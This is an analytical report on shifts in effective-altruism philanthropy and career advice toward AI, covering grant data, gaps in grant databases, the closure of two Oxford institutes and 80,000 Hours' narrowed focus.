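Averaging assumes that organisations with two causes split their grants about evenly between them, which nobody checked. The assumption has little effect on AI's share, which would be 82% at the minimum and 89% at the maximum, but a large effect on the figure for other catastrophic risks, where the maximum is nearly ten times the minimum. That minimum is a single $30,000 grant to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

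The analyst, who studied earlier rounds in less depth, has the impression that they were more varied, with more money for nuclear risk, general resilience to catastrophes, policy outside AI and biology, and research on which causes deserve priority. AI was already the largest cause then, but its share was smaller. Many earlier grantees had recently turned to AI, so the fund's AI share could have risen without Tallinn replacing any of them.

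The count has no category for foundational research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) allows a rough estimate, because it lists four recipients that plausibly qualify: the Center on Long-Term Risk ($200,000), the Worldview Investigation Team at the think tank Rethink Priorities ($166,000), Forethought Research ($103,000) and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative ($60,000). Together they received $529,000, or about 1.5% of the round.

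That share depends on which grants count as foundational. A strict count might exclude the Center on Long-Term Risk and Forethought, since both work largely on AI. A looser one might add the $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, which does abstract work meant for AI safety. By any of these counts, foundational research received a very small part of the round.

The fund asks its evaluators to estimate the marginal value of funding each applicant, so an excellent group that other donors already support can receive little. The small amounts therefore don't necessarily mean that the evaluators had a low opinion of these groups.

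### Whether AI money displaced other work

Global totals suggest that most of the new AI money added to existing giving rather than being diverted from other causes. Jacco, an EA Forum user, initially concluded otherwise after compiling several years of grants by funders connected to effective altruism. In those grants, total giving appeared to have declined steadily since 2022, and AI and other longtermist work seemed to be drawing money away from global health.

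Much of that pattern came from incomplete data. Jacco had to project 2025 totals from the part of the year that seemed complete, for example by doubling GiveWell's grants from January to June. A commenter pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, about $155 million more than the projection. Someone else found that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

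Jacco added the missing money and other funders, and withdrew the claim that total funding was falling. GiveWell's grants now looked stable. The corrected figures undermine the original claim of a decline, but they include unpublished grants only for 2024 and 2025, so they don't establish a reliable trend from 2022 onwards.

A commenter then asked whether AI had crowded out other longtermist causes. Jacco did a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants and found that, compared with the previous five years or so, AI received more money and the other areas received about the same, so on those figures AI had not crowded them out.

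The commenter was not convinced, because several well-known organisations outside AI had been shrinking, including ALLFED, which had made large cuts, and two other institutes that study catastrophic risks. Jacco replied that the breakdown left out Tallinn's fund and EA Funds, and used Open Philanthropy's own categories.

The total for areas outside AI can hold steady or rise despite severe cuts to research on nuclear war, food shortages or global priorities, because "other areas" includes biosecurity, which is large enough to hide the loss of much smaller fields. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose by $35 million between 2024 and 2025, more than doubling. The increase was about six times what Open Philanthropy gave GPI in 2023, its best year.

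*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) has the most recent totals, which come mainly from a survey of organisations. Moore works for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Giving through the surveyed organisations rose from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025. The share for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% to 30%, or from roughly $240 million to $600 million. Giving to all other causes also rose, from about $960 million to $1.4 billion.

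Nearly all the growth in catastrophic-risk money came from Coefficient. Excluding Coefficient, the total nearly doubled while the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%, so the dollar amount for those risks was around $100 million in both years. Moore's shares are rough, and the survey lacks 2025 figures for some funders, including Macroscopic. But only a very large error in the shares would turn the growth outside catastrophic risks into a decline.

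AI grants can displace foundational research within a funder even when total giving grows. Berger says Coefficient still makes some "zero-sum budget decisions" and that grantmakers' time is scarce. In September, Coefficient said staff time was the main limit on doing more. If a grantmaker spends a month on a $70 million expansion of an AI lab, that month isn't available for a philosophy institute. Foundational research could therefore lose out even when there is plenty of money, particularly because its grants are small compared with the new AI grants and may take just as long to assess.

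### What the databases leave out

Coefficient's public database still lacks many grants, including those to Resolution and Redwood. Manifund found 189 grants for 2025 under the transformative AI fund and 43 under the fund for catastrophic risks, yet Coefficient's technical safety team alone reports more than 200. For 2026, the database lists $287 million under the two funds, less than Coefficient committed in August.

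Coefficient reports $351 million for 2025, while the grants in the transformative AI fund's list total $324.3 million. Manifund also treats this difference as a sign of unpublished grants. This inference is less certain, because some of the fieldbuilding money may be listed under the other fund.

The totals also keep changing, even for past years. The 2025 figure for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million during two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient changed the date or category of some grants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's database, the 2026 total more than doubled within two weeks when seven old grants appeared. Even after that increase, EA Funds' own payout chart shows over twice as much.

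Aggregators inherit these gaps and sometimes add their own. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a site that covers only funders who publish their grants. A reader soon noticed that the site had no Coefficient grants after September, although Coefficient's own website listed some, and Foerster fixed the problem. Until then, a plot of the data would have wrongly shown Coefficient's giving stopping after September.

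Manifund tries to make its database, Trace, more complete by estimating what funders do not report. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database contained $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in August 2026. By November it contained $3.5 billion, though some of the increase may be older grants added since August. For one fund, only 9% of the $47 million in Trace consists of identified grants. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong, so sorting Trace by cause would not give a reliable total for foundational research.

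Even accurate grant labels would reveal little about the shift, because funders do not use a category for foundational questions. Open Philanthropy filed its first three GPI grants under "Other Areas" and the last three under global catastrophic risks, although GPI's mission had not changed. It spread eight FHI grants over four categories. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) is listed under risks from advanced AI, so a search by category would count general support for FHI as AI safety money.

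Some grants fund several kinds of work. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $2.1 million for six programmes, including animal welfare, surveys and AI policy. Only one of the six, Worldview Investigations, is clearly foundational. An equal split would give that programme $350,000, but Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown.

Searching by name also misses grants that went through another organisation. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* records about $1.8 million that Open Philanthropy gave in December 2022 towards an office for FHI and several neighbouring groups. The money went to Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity, so the grant is not among the eight listed for FHI. Longterm Wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check, so it is weaker evidence than the funder's own listing.

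### A recount for the two institutes

Funding for foundational work is easiest to follow by year in the grants to FHI and GPI. The figures here include Open Philanthropy's listed grants and the office grant, each counted in the year it was awarded.

| Year | FHI | GPI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.0M | none | $2.0M |
| 2018 | $12.3M | $3.1M | $15.4M |
| 2020 | none dated | $3.3M | $3.3M |
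| 2021 | $3.5M | $3.3M | $6.9M |
| 2022 | $1.8M | $2.3M | $4.1M |
| 2023 | none dated | $5.6M | $5.6M |
| 2024 and 2025 | none dated | none | none |
| Date unclear | $2.7M | none | $2.7M |

GPI's 2018 figure includes a supplement from 2019. From 2018 to 2023, the two institutes together received about $6 million a year from Open Philanthropy. This total overstates the money for foundational research, because Open Philanthropy meant the large 2018 award to FHI to cover AI and biosecurity as well as macrostrategy, and because other groups shared the office. Other donors would add something to the total.

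The yearly pattern is also misleading. Most of these grants paid for several years of work, so the zeros at the end do not mean that the research stopped in 2024.

A count of grants to two institutes will fall to zero once both have closed, whatever their funder thinks of the research. A fair test would include the places that took over such work, but there is little public evidence about them. In his letter, Berger calls Forethought, a research nonprofit, an excellent home for the big-picture AI research that some of his senior staff left Coefficient to do. He adds that Coefficient can support such work in some cases.

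Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $2.4 million to cover its basic budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. Coefficient and Longview had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors in their networks. Gifts from those donors might never appear in either organisation's database. The visible grants are much smaller: $103,000 from Tallinn's fund in 2025, and $200,000 through Manifund in February 2026.

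If Forethought raised the full amount it asked for, that money would replace a good part of what the two Oxford institutes used to receive each year, although the research would be more focused on AI. If it raised only the grants visible in public records, the decline would be severe. We can't tell from those records which is closer to the truth, so the drop to zero is poor evidence that funders abandoned foundational research.

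### What the closures could have paid for

The recount is precise enough to show that the closures freed little money. GPI's last listed award was $3.1 million, or 2% of the $157 million that Coefficient's technical safety team granted in 2025. Together, the two institutes received about $6 million in a typical year, or about 4% of the team's 2025 total. The team's grants grew by $111 million in a single year, more than 18 times what the institutes typically received.

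Coefficient therefore did not need to close GPI to pay for AI safety, since a small fraction of the increase would have kept GPI going. If GPI did ask for a renewal and Coefficient refused, the refusal more likely reflected a judgement about GPI's future work or about how to use grantmakers' time than a shortage of money.

Another grant to Oxford is a closer comparison. In March 2025, four months before GPI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended £4.3 million (about $5.4 million) for a new programme at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, the money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics over four years to do technical analysis to help people govern AI effectively. Tallinn's fund recommended another $311,000 for the initiative that year.

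Open Philanthropy was therefore still willing to fund several years of academic research at Oxford, and the university was still willing to accept the money. The programme costs about $1.4 million a year, somewhat less than the roughly $2.3 million a year that GPI averaged from this funder. The programme started just as GPI was about to end, which does not fit well with either a general retreat from universities or a need to save money.

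The governance grant is good evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted to start in 2025, but weaker evidence of why it stopped funding GPI. The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy preferred technical work on AI governance to more global priorities research, but the two programmes also had different leaders and different hosts within Oxford, and GPI may already have decided to close.

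## What the funders say about their reasons

Coefficient Giving, EA Funds and Longview Philanthropy have all given public reasons for their recent decisions. Coefficient's leaders mostly write about urgency. They expect transformative AI soon and want research that helps them decide what to fund. None of the three funders gave as a reason that foundational research has become less valuable. The last leader of one of Coefficient's research teams came closest to judging the value of research when explaining why the organisation closed the team.

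### The bottleneck in technical safety

In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger describes how the organization's view of technical AI safety changed. When it began funding the field in 2015, it lacked talented people to support and what he calls strategic clarity. By early 2025, more capable AI systems had made safety experiments easier, and his staff concluded that the main shortage was now of money and talent rather than useful research paradigms.

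A research paradigm is a shared way of framing a problem and recognising progress on it. In AI control, for example, researchers assume that a model may be trying to do harm and test whether their safeguards would stop it. A researcher who accepts that framing can start designing an experiment straight away, while one without a paradigm must first work out what to measure.

If Berger is right, inventing paradigms has a lower marginal value than it used to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing paradigms offer 50 good projects and the field has people and money for 80 teams, each working on one project. Thirty teams have nothing useful to do, so a theorist whose new idea opens up ten more projects gives ten of them work. If the paradigms instead offer 200 projects to the same 80 teams, ten more add nothing, because every team already has a good project.

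This reasoning treats all paradigms as equally good. A new one that made each of the 80 teams 10% more productive would add as much as eight extra teams, even if there were already more projects than the teams could take on. The existing paradigms might also fail on AI systems much more capable than today's, in which case the field would have plenty of projects but lack the ideas it most needs. Berger does not discuss either possibility.

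Later events mostly support him. Coefficient invited proposals on a detailed list of research directions, and its technical safety team then made more than 200 grants that year. Few good proposals would have arrived if researchers had still lacked ideas. But Coefficient also simplified its approval process for that call, so some of the growth in grants came from quicker decisions. The grants show only that people had plausible projects, and it is too early to say how much safer those projects will make AI.

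The claim is only about technical safety, not about how to value future lives, what people might owe to conscious AI systems, or how humanity should govern itself after AGI. Those subjects may still lack agreed methods. If they do, and their questions are answerable, Berger's reasoning suggests that another good theorist could contribute most there.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, listed the areas covered by its programme for bringing new people into work on transformative AI. They were technical alignment, model evaluation and forecasting, governance, information security and the economics of AI. The list was explicitly open-ended but did not include philosophy.

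Berger also says that many of Coefficient's best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder. Coefficient would have missed these if it had only compared the available applications. The same could be true of foundational research, so a lack of good proposals from philosophers would not settle whether Coefficient should help create a successor to GPI.

### Urgency and the money to come

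Emily Oehlsen, president of Coefficient Giving, gave two main reasons in September for the surge in AI grants. She thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and she has moved her own forecast earlier because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and her daily use of the technology. She also expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient would rather build them up now than leave those donors with too few places to give.

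Neither reason implies that foundational questions matter less. Short timelines count against any project that needs ten years to become useful, whether in engineering or philosophy. The argument about new donors could even favour foundational research, since it takes longer to train a philosopher than to expand most organisations, and donors with billions to spend will want to know what to aim for.

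Berger's change of mind deserves some weight because he was at first sceptical about Coefficient's AI work and spent most of his time there on global health. He now writes that people with short timelines have made much more accurate predictions than he has. Even so, both leaders hedge. Berger describes a diversified approach to AI that does not rely on a single theory of how to make it go well, and Oehlsen thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

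Some of the impatience has nothing to do with AI. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that she still thinks about the years lost on lead exposure, which does irreversible harm to children. She concluded that uncertainty need not mean inaction, and that she and her husband should spend their money faster. A donor who feels this way about lead will probably be impatient with slow research on any subject.

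### The team that Coefficient closed

Coefficient's catastrophic-risk division lost both of its research teams during 2025. The Global Catastrophic Risks Cause Prioritization team did research to guide the division's strategy and grants. In a 2023 hiring notice, Open Philanthropy called it "not a formal focus area" but said it was recruiting. Jason Schukraft, who led the team at the time, took part that October in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a public question session about more than 20 new jobs in the division.

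The team was still growing in 2024, when Open Philanthropy advertised summer internships on it. Luca Righetti, a research fellow on the team, published an essay arguing that tests for dangerous AI capabilities should be harder, and Open Philanthropy promoted it in its newsletter. Late that year Open Philanthropy was looking for a new head of the division, who would oversee cause prioritisation among other duties. Oehlsen took charge of the AI safety and biosecurity grants around March 2025, and the team closed a few months later. The closure may therefore be partly due to a new leader reorganising the division.

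Coefficient does not seem to have announced the closure. A user named Ozzie wrote on the EA Forum that it was a bit sad to find the team gone. The person who had led the team for its final year replied that it "never really achieved product-market fit", a start-up term for making something that enough customers want.

The research team's customers were the division's grantmaking teams, which already had wide remits and knew more than the researchers about their fields and the people in them. In practice the researchers helped those teams with assorted projects and tried to improve how they evaluated grants. The division's leaders decided that the research team was not on course to answer their most important strategic questions, and that its members could do more good elsewhere. One former member, Bernard, is now a programme officer in the same division.

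The former lead says the team was not really doing cause prioritisation as most people understand it. Closing it therefore removed less foundational research than its name suggests. The leaders also seem to have thought the strategic questions were important, since they criticised the team for not being on track to answer them.

Coefficient Giving was still comparing causes in May 2026, when it was expanding its global health prioritisation team. The new staff would help choose and launch funds of $100 million or more. The former lead says that a separate research team works better in global health, where researchers can study an unfamiliar literature and build quantitative models. That explanation fits the difference between the two divisions better than a general loss of interest in prioritisation does.

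### The team that people left

The Worldview Investigations team did longer and more speculative research. One of its members was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. According to Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith*, he joined in 2018 and studied the computing power of the human brain, the existential risk from power-seeking AI, and whether AI systems might scheme against their developers.

Tom Davidson's reports were of the same kind. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* summarises one from 2021 on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson found it plausible that the rate could be ten times higher by 2100. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2%. In a second report, from 2023, Davidson examined how long it would take to get from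 AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them.

This team ended in the second half of 2025 because its members left for other jobs. The former lead of the prioritisation team says no one at the top decided to close it. Berger names Davidson, Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra (who wrote a long forecast of transformative AI in 2020) among the big-picture AI staff who left that year, and writes that he is very sad to lose them.

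However, Coefficient could have tried to replace them. It directed more than $1 billion that year, and in March 2026 Berger still described a new research team as something it might build. Either the work was not an urgent priority or suitable people were hard to find.

Critics outside the organisation have suggested why a funder might lose confidence in such research. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* complains that Cotra's report gave a median estimate of 30 years until AGI, and that Carlsmith's put the risk of disaster at only about 5%. Berger does not blame either report for his slow change of mind, and says he and Coefficient benefited hugely from Cotra's and Carlsmith's work. The same critic recalls Open Philanthropy staff saying that views like those in the reports would affect which groups got money. If so, the research was influential, and mistakes in it would be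 a reason both to trust it less and to do more of it.

### Whether Coefficient has rebuilt its research

Berger's letter is evidence that Coefficient still wants big-picture research. He describes a growing need for researchers who can turn outside work into a grantmaking strategy. He gives the example of the large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety research and a plan for funding such work. In a footnote, he adds that rebuilding an AI research team was a potential priority for 2026.

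The rebuilding had begun by June, when Coefficient Giving advertised several research posts in *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*. The most senior hire would work directly with Oehlsen on questions such as how good a grant must be to be worth funding, how shorter timelines should change priorities, and which new teams to start, and might later build a small team.

The other jobs were in a group, run by Claire Zabel, that prepares for the possibility that transformative AI arrives very soon. Some researchers would look for projects that could make good use of tens of billions of dollars. Others would study which physical technologies advanced AI might suddenly make possible, such as nanotechnology or self-replicating machines, and what could be done about them. These are macrostrategy questions, and the advertisement uses that word.

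Researchers would work very differently from those at FHI or on the Worldview Investigations team. Coefficient wanted the senior researcher to serve the organisation's needs rather than pursue an open-ended agenda. It warned that the jobs might not suit people who like to go off and work on one question for a year, or who mainly want to publish. Davidson's two public reports, published two years apart, would not have fitted this way of working well.

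A fuller version of the advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, explains the hurry by saying that transformative AI is plausibly one to four years away. On that schedule, a report that takes two years could easily come too late for the decisions it was meant to inform.

It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving has filled the posts. In its monthly updates into the autumn, it named new senior staff for American public policy, global health research, aid policy and advice to donors, but nobody to lead research on catastrophic risks. The updates do not list every hire, so this is only weak evidence that the senior post was still empty.

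### Whether grantmaking is a kind of research

Ozzie complained more broadly that too few people study prioritisation and strategy for catastrophic risks. Ozzie thought some large projects would probably need a team, and it was unclear who else would take them on. Another user asked whether the closure really meant that Coefficient was doing less of this thinking. The former lead conceded that the division no longer had much capacity for pure research, but said its grantmaking was "fairly contiguous with research in practice".

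Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a hiring page from spring 2026, similarly describes a grant investigation as "a focused, practical research project" on whether to fund something and how generously. According to the page, Zabel's group does original macrostrategy research, and the AI governance team funds "fundamental strategic research" by others. Some researchers also work inside the grantmaking teams. MATS's profile *Damon Binder* describes a former FHI researcher who is now on Coefficient's biosecurity team and also studies whether AI could enable other dangerous technologies.

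Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team and was recruiting for it, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that donors hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety but that very few people could find and vet projects for them. One commenter, who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that a lack of grantmakers was the bottleneck. That fund's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and the commenter could name five good organisations able to absorb another $10 million.

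Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other donors, that some of their extra spending would fall below Coefficient's standard, and that other groups were waiting for a review. He also said his team would probably use most of any staff time it gained to develop strategy for particular areas and create new organisations. Coefficient had already closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work. So it still needs to work out, among other things, which organisations ought to exist. This is a strategic question, though a much narrower one than FHI used to ask.

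The funders' reply is therefore fair about applied strategy but much weaker about basic questions, because a grant investigation starts from a field that somebody has already chosen. A grantmaker deciding whether to give an AI control lab $70 million will learn a lot about AI control, but has little reason to ask whether reducing extinction risk matters more than establishing good political institutions.

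Faster grantmaking makes this worse. Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an AI safety institute. That may well have been the right decision, but 12 days is too short to do much research.

In its June advertisement, Coefficient also concedes much of Ozzie's point. It says the division's leaders lack the time or specialised knowledge to answer many of the questions that should guide their decisions.

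### The Long-Term Future Fund and its replacement

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, shares some of Ozzie's concern. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh doubts that evaluators' time is the biggest obstacle to spending billions well. Parikh thinks a more important factor is the ability of people in AI safety to notice important considerations that others have missed and act on them. Full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that ability, because grantmakers spend little time doing the work they judge.

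The fund had relied on part-time managers for this reason, and in August 2026 they stepped back. Parikh, who was not speaking for the other managers, gives several reasons:

- When the fund started, few others made grants in AI safety. Larger funders have since set up programmes for technical research, policy and career changes.
- The managers had other work that they thought would do more good, such as Habryka's new funding platform.
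- Many of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to political advocacy. They created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, and Parikh had begun to avoid some of them.

None of these reasons is a judgement about foundational research. They also fit the fund's record, since it had almost stopped making grants well before it closed. Its managers kept control of $2.8 million of the remaining money and gave the other $0.9 million to its successor.

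The successor's remit is better evidence of EA Funds' reasons, because EA Funds could have kept the old one. The Transformative AI Fund prioritizes technical safety and AI governance, including governance after AGI, and expects to make few grants on flourishing futures or digital sentience. It will support work on nuclear and biological risks only where they involve AI, because EA Funds sees fewer opportunities elsewhere in those fields and has little expertise in them.

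EA Funds gives no comparable reason for expecting so few grants on the other two subjects. Its main argument is that it expects far more money to arrive than existing organisations can use, so it wants to help people start new ones, usually with less than $150,000 each. That argument doesn't depend on the subject, and a grant of that size could pay for a philosopher's work on digital sentience as easily as for a new policy group. The choice of subjects must therefore rest on a separate judgement about what matters most as AI develops, or on an estimate of who will apply.

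### Longview's public fund

A second pooled fund closed at about the same time. Longview Philanthropy opened its Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 so that ordinary donors could support work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. More than 2,000 people contributed and the fund granted over $3.5 million, according to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview closed the fund because a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors.

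The figures make this plausible. In 2025, Longview raised $1.5 million for the fund from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each. The total was about 2.5% of the $60 million that Manifund attributes to Longview for the year. The fund did attract donors, but a single wealthy client could easily give more than all of them combined.

The fund's closure provides almost no evidence about foundational research, because Longview had designed the fund for "legible" work, meaning work whose value ordinary donors could readily see. Few papers on population ethics fit that description. Longview also kept a separate fund for nuclear weapons policy, so it was not simply turning from other risks to AI.

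Small donors have fewer funds to give to. Giving What We Can had relied on only these two funds to allocate donations for reducing catastrophic risks. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it then approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's nuclear fund was ready for evaluation. Giving What We Can will hold at least some donations made from October 2026 onward until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027.

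### Words and costly choices

Stated reasons are weaker evidence than choices that involve a sacrifice, because a funder can praise research without giving anything up. Berger would probably have written warmly about colleagues who had just left, whatever he thought of their reports. His letter and the job advertisements were also meant to attract recruits, which is a reason to make the work sound important. Longview's explanation, that its strengths lie elsewhere, is one an organisation can give without offending anyone. The remark about product-market fit is more credible than most because it reflects badly on a team the speaker had led.

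Funders can also sincerely praise past research without wanting to fund more of it. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes Berger crediting a philosophical approach for Coefficient's early interest in AI safety. On that approach, the stakes were high enough to justify attention even though the chance of an enormous effect seemed low. Berger could believe that this reasoning was extremely valuable ten years ago and still think that another $1 million for such work would now do less good than the same amount spent on safety experiments.

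Money is no longer Coefficient's main constraint. A senior researcher's pay of up to $416,000 is about 0.04% of the $1 billion it expects to spend on AI. It says it lacks staff time, so its staffing decisions are better evidence of what it values than its praise is. In 2025 its leaders closed a research team and moved people into other work, which suggests that they valued that team's research less than grantmaking at the margin. A year later they were willing to have Oehlsen spend some time working closely with a new researcher.

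The new posts are all for research to guide spending on AI or other catastrophic risks. None is for questions of value, such as how good a life must be for its existence to make the world better. This is weak evidence of what Coefficient thinks of such questions, because a funder would more naturally pay a university or an independent institute to study them than hire its own philosophers.

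## Career advisers turn to AGI, and whether their audience agrees

80,000 Hours influences where people work, somewhat as Coefficient Giving influences where money goes. In March 2025 it decided to put nearly all its new effort into AI. It still recommends work on macrostrategy, mainly about AI, but has largely stopped studying careers in other fields. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, which supports its reason for hurrying. Most people in the effective altruism movement agree that AI is a high priority, but in 2024 they rated global health about as highly.

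### What 80,000 Hours changed

The organisation takes its name from the number of hours in an average career. It publishes articles, a career guide, videos and a podcast, runs a job board, advises people individually and searches for candidates on behalf of employers. In 2025 it changed how closely its own work follows its list of pressing problems, but not the order of the list, which risks from AI had topped since 2016.

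80,000 Hours told readers in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* to expect no new articles for the foreseeable future on topics unrelated to making AGI go well. Writers were its scarcest resource, and an article about global health takes a writer away from one about AI. Listing a job takes very little work by comparison, so the job board still includes jobs in other fields, though they have to meet a higher standard than before.

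Advisers already prioritised people interested in AI, but the podcast had covered many subjects and so had to change more. The organisation also planned to expand its headhunting and approach promising people directly. Its old articles and recordings stayed online, but those on other causes might become less prominent.

80,000 Hours still went ahead with a general career guide for bookshops, because the text was nearly ready and it had a publisher. It also considered its recent updates on mirror biology, the study of organisms built from mirror-image molecules, important enough to make, though they were not directly about AI. But it would do "little to no" research on careers outside AI and less to build the effective altruism movement, and it acknowledged that both would become more neglected as a result.

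### The argument for concentrating

The case for the shift has four steps:

1. AGI may plausibly arrive by 2030, judging by the resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress.
2. People can influence how AGI turns out more easily now, before governments and companies have settled the laws and norms for it.
3. The risks are large and people have done fairly little to reduce them, so additional work should be valuable.
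4. 80,000 Hours could bring more people into this work, but it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. It should therefore cover AI first.

Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the last, because a general adviser might recruit more people to AI than a specialist would. Suppose a general website attracts 1,000 readers, most of them curious about climate change or poverty, and 50 of the 1,000 (5%) end up working on AI. A specialist website with 400 readers would match that only if 12.5% of its readers did the same.

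In the discussion below the original announcement, 80,000 Hours conceded that narrowing its focus might drive away part of its traditional audience and could even reduce its impact on AI. But it thought that staying broad also had drawbacks, such as failing to reach new audiences and giving readers a misleading picture of what it believed.

80,000 Hours has since revised the first step, replacing "AGI by 2030" on its website with "AGI within the next decade" early in 2026. It explains in a footnote that it still finds 2030 plausible, but now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period a probability above 50%.

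80,000 Hours kept its strategy, and in May justified it by calling the largest risks from advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026). The strategy therefore seems to depend more on how important the organisation thinks AI is than on whether AGI arrives by 2030.

### Whether it demoted foundational research

Foundational research can pass 80,000 Hours' test of helping AI go better. The organisation's lists of recommended problems and careers better show what has passed in practice.

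In April 2024, the 80,000 Hours website menu listed global priorities research as a separate problem area. That August, "Research into global priorities" was one of the organization's 11 priority career paths, according to the prediction-market question *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* (2024). By June 2026, the menu featured 13 problems, and global priorities research was no longer among them.

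Some of its subject matter remained under other names. Six of the 13 were "emerging priorities", including the moral status of digital minds, space governance and s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Philosophers at the Oxford institutes could have worked on any of these. Global health and factory farming were also still listed, as core problems.

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours listed macrostrategy research among the 24 careers on its *Top career paths* page, describing it as mapping how AI will transform the world and determining priorities. It labelled six others as key bottlenecks: AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, biosecurity, US electoral politics, expanding organisations, and technical governance, which connects technical expertise with policy.

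Neither macrostrategy nor technical AI safety research got that label, so the list does not support the idea that 80,000 Hours now ranks technical research above strategy. 80,000 Hours seems to think the field most lacks people who can fund, build and expand things, which fits Muehlhauser's complaint that AI safety has too few grantmakers. Macrostrategy's position on the page means little, because most of the list is now alphabetical, whereas 80,000 Hours still ranked its career paths roughly by expected impact in September 2025.

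The strongest sign of continued interest is that 80,000 Hours published a guide to macrostrategy in April 2026, when new topics had to meet a high standard. The guide, by Zershaaneh Qureshi, was based on an in-depth investigation. 80,000 Hours called macrostrategy "a very neglected path" when it announced the guide on the EA Forum.

Qureshi gives several reasons for the work. Some important issues have probably not been found yet, and 80,000 Hours is probably not ranking the known ones in the best way. People also disagree about how to judge whether one future is better than another. That disagreement is a reason to study basic questions of value, which Coefficient Giving's 2026 research posts did not cover.

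80,000 Hours therefore seems to value foundational research on AI at least as much as before. It gives less prominence to academic research on global priorities that has no connection to AI. That research no longer has its own place on either list, and the organisation is unlikely to write anything new about it.

### Objections from readers

Several critics worried about newcomers. A commenter called Rocky was excited by the new direction but still wanted there to be an adviser for all causes. Rocky doubted that smaller projects could soon match the trust and search rankings that 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed in short timelines.

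80,000 Hours agreed about the specialists and said that such work was within its remit wherever it mattered for a world with advanced AI. It added that its career guide would still show readers how to compare causes for themselves.

An earlier *EA Survey* gives a rough idea of what the movement could lose. It asked people whether they would still have become involved if the movement had done little about the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought it at least probable that they would have, and almost a third thought it more likely that they would not.

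The loss from one organisation's change should be much smaller than a third, since the rest of the movement still works on those causes. But the survey included only people who had joined, so it missed anyone who was put off joining. In a review covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports that it remained a top entry point into the movement, though only the last few months of that period came after the shift.

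Rocky proposed launching the AGI work under a new name and keeping at least a lean version of the old organisation. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. Its main decision, though, was how to use its existing staff and website, and it felt that the site did not convey how urgent AI was. A new site would also have had to build an audience from nothing. That was a good reason to change the old site if AGI was five years away, but a weaker one if AGI is more likely to take ten.

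Others asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI stalled at an impressive but not transformative level. Staff accepted that their reputation might suffer, but preferred to state their uncertain view openly. They pointed out that slow progress would be good news for the world. An adviser that had played down AI could also look foolish if progress was fast.

The Forum user BiologyTranslated had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity after browsing 80,000 Hours' list of problems. BiologyTranslated objected mainly to the lack of warning, arguing in *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* that notice would have given other advisers, such as Probably Good, time to prepare. A commenter answered that the announcement was mostly "a codification of what has been long true", because the movement's most influential people had focused on AI for years. The commenter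 also said that a blunt statement helped young people make informed decisions.

If that commenter is right, the announcement is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind in 2025. 80,000 Hours' own account partly supports this, because many of its staff already considered AI the top priority. But their expectations about timing had changed, and most would not have predicted five years earlier that AGI could come so soon.

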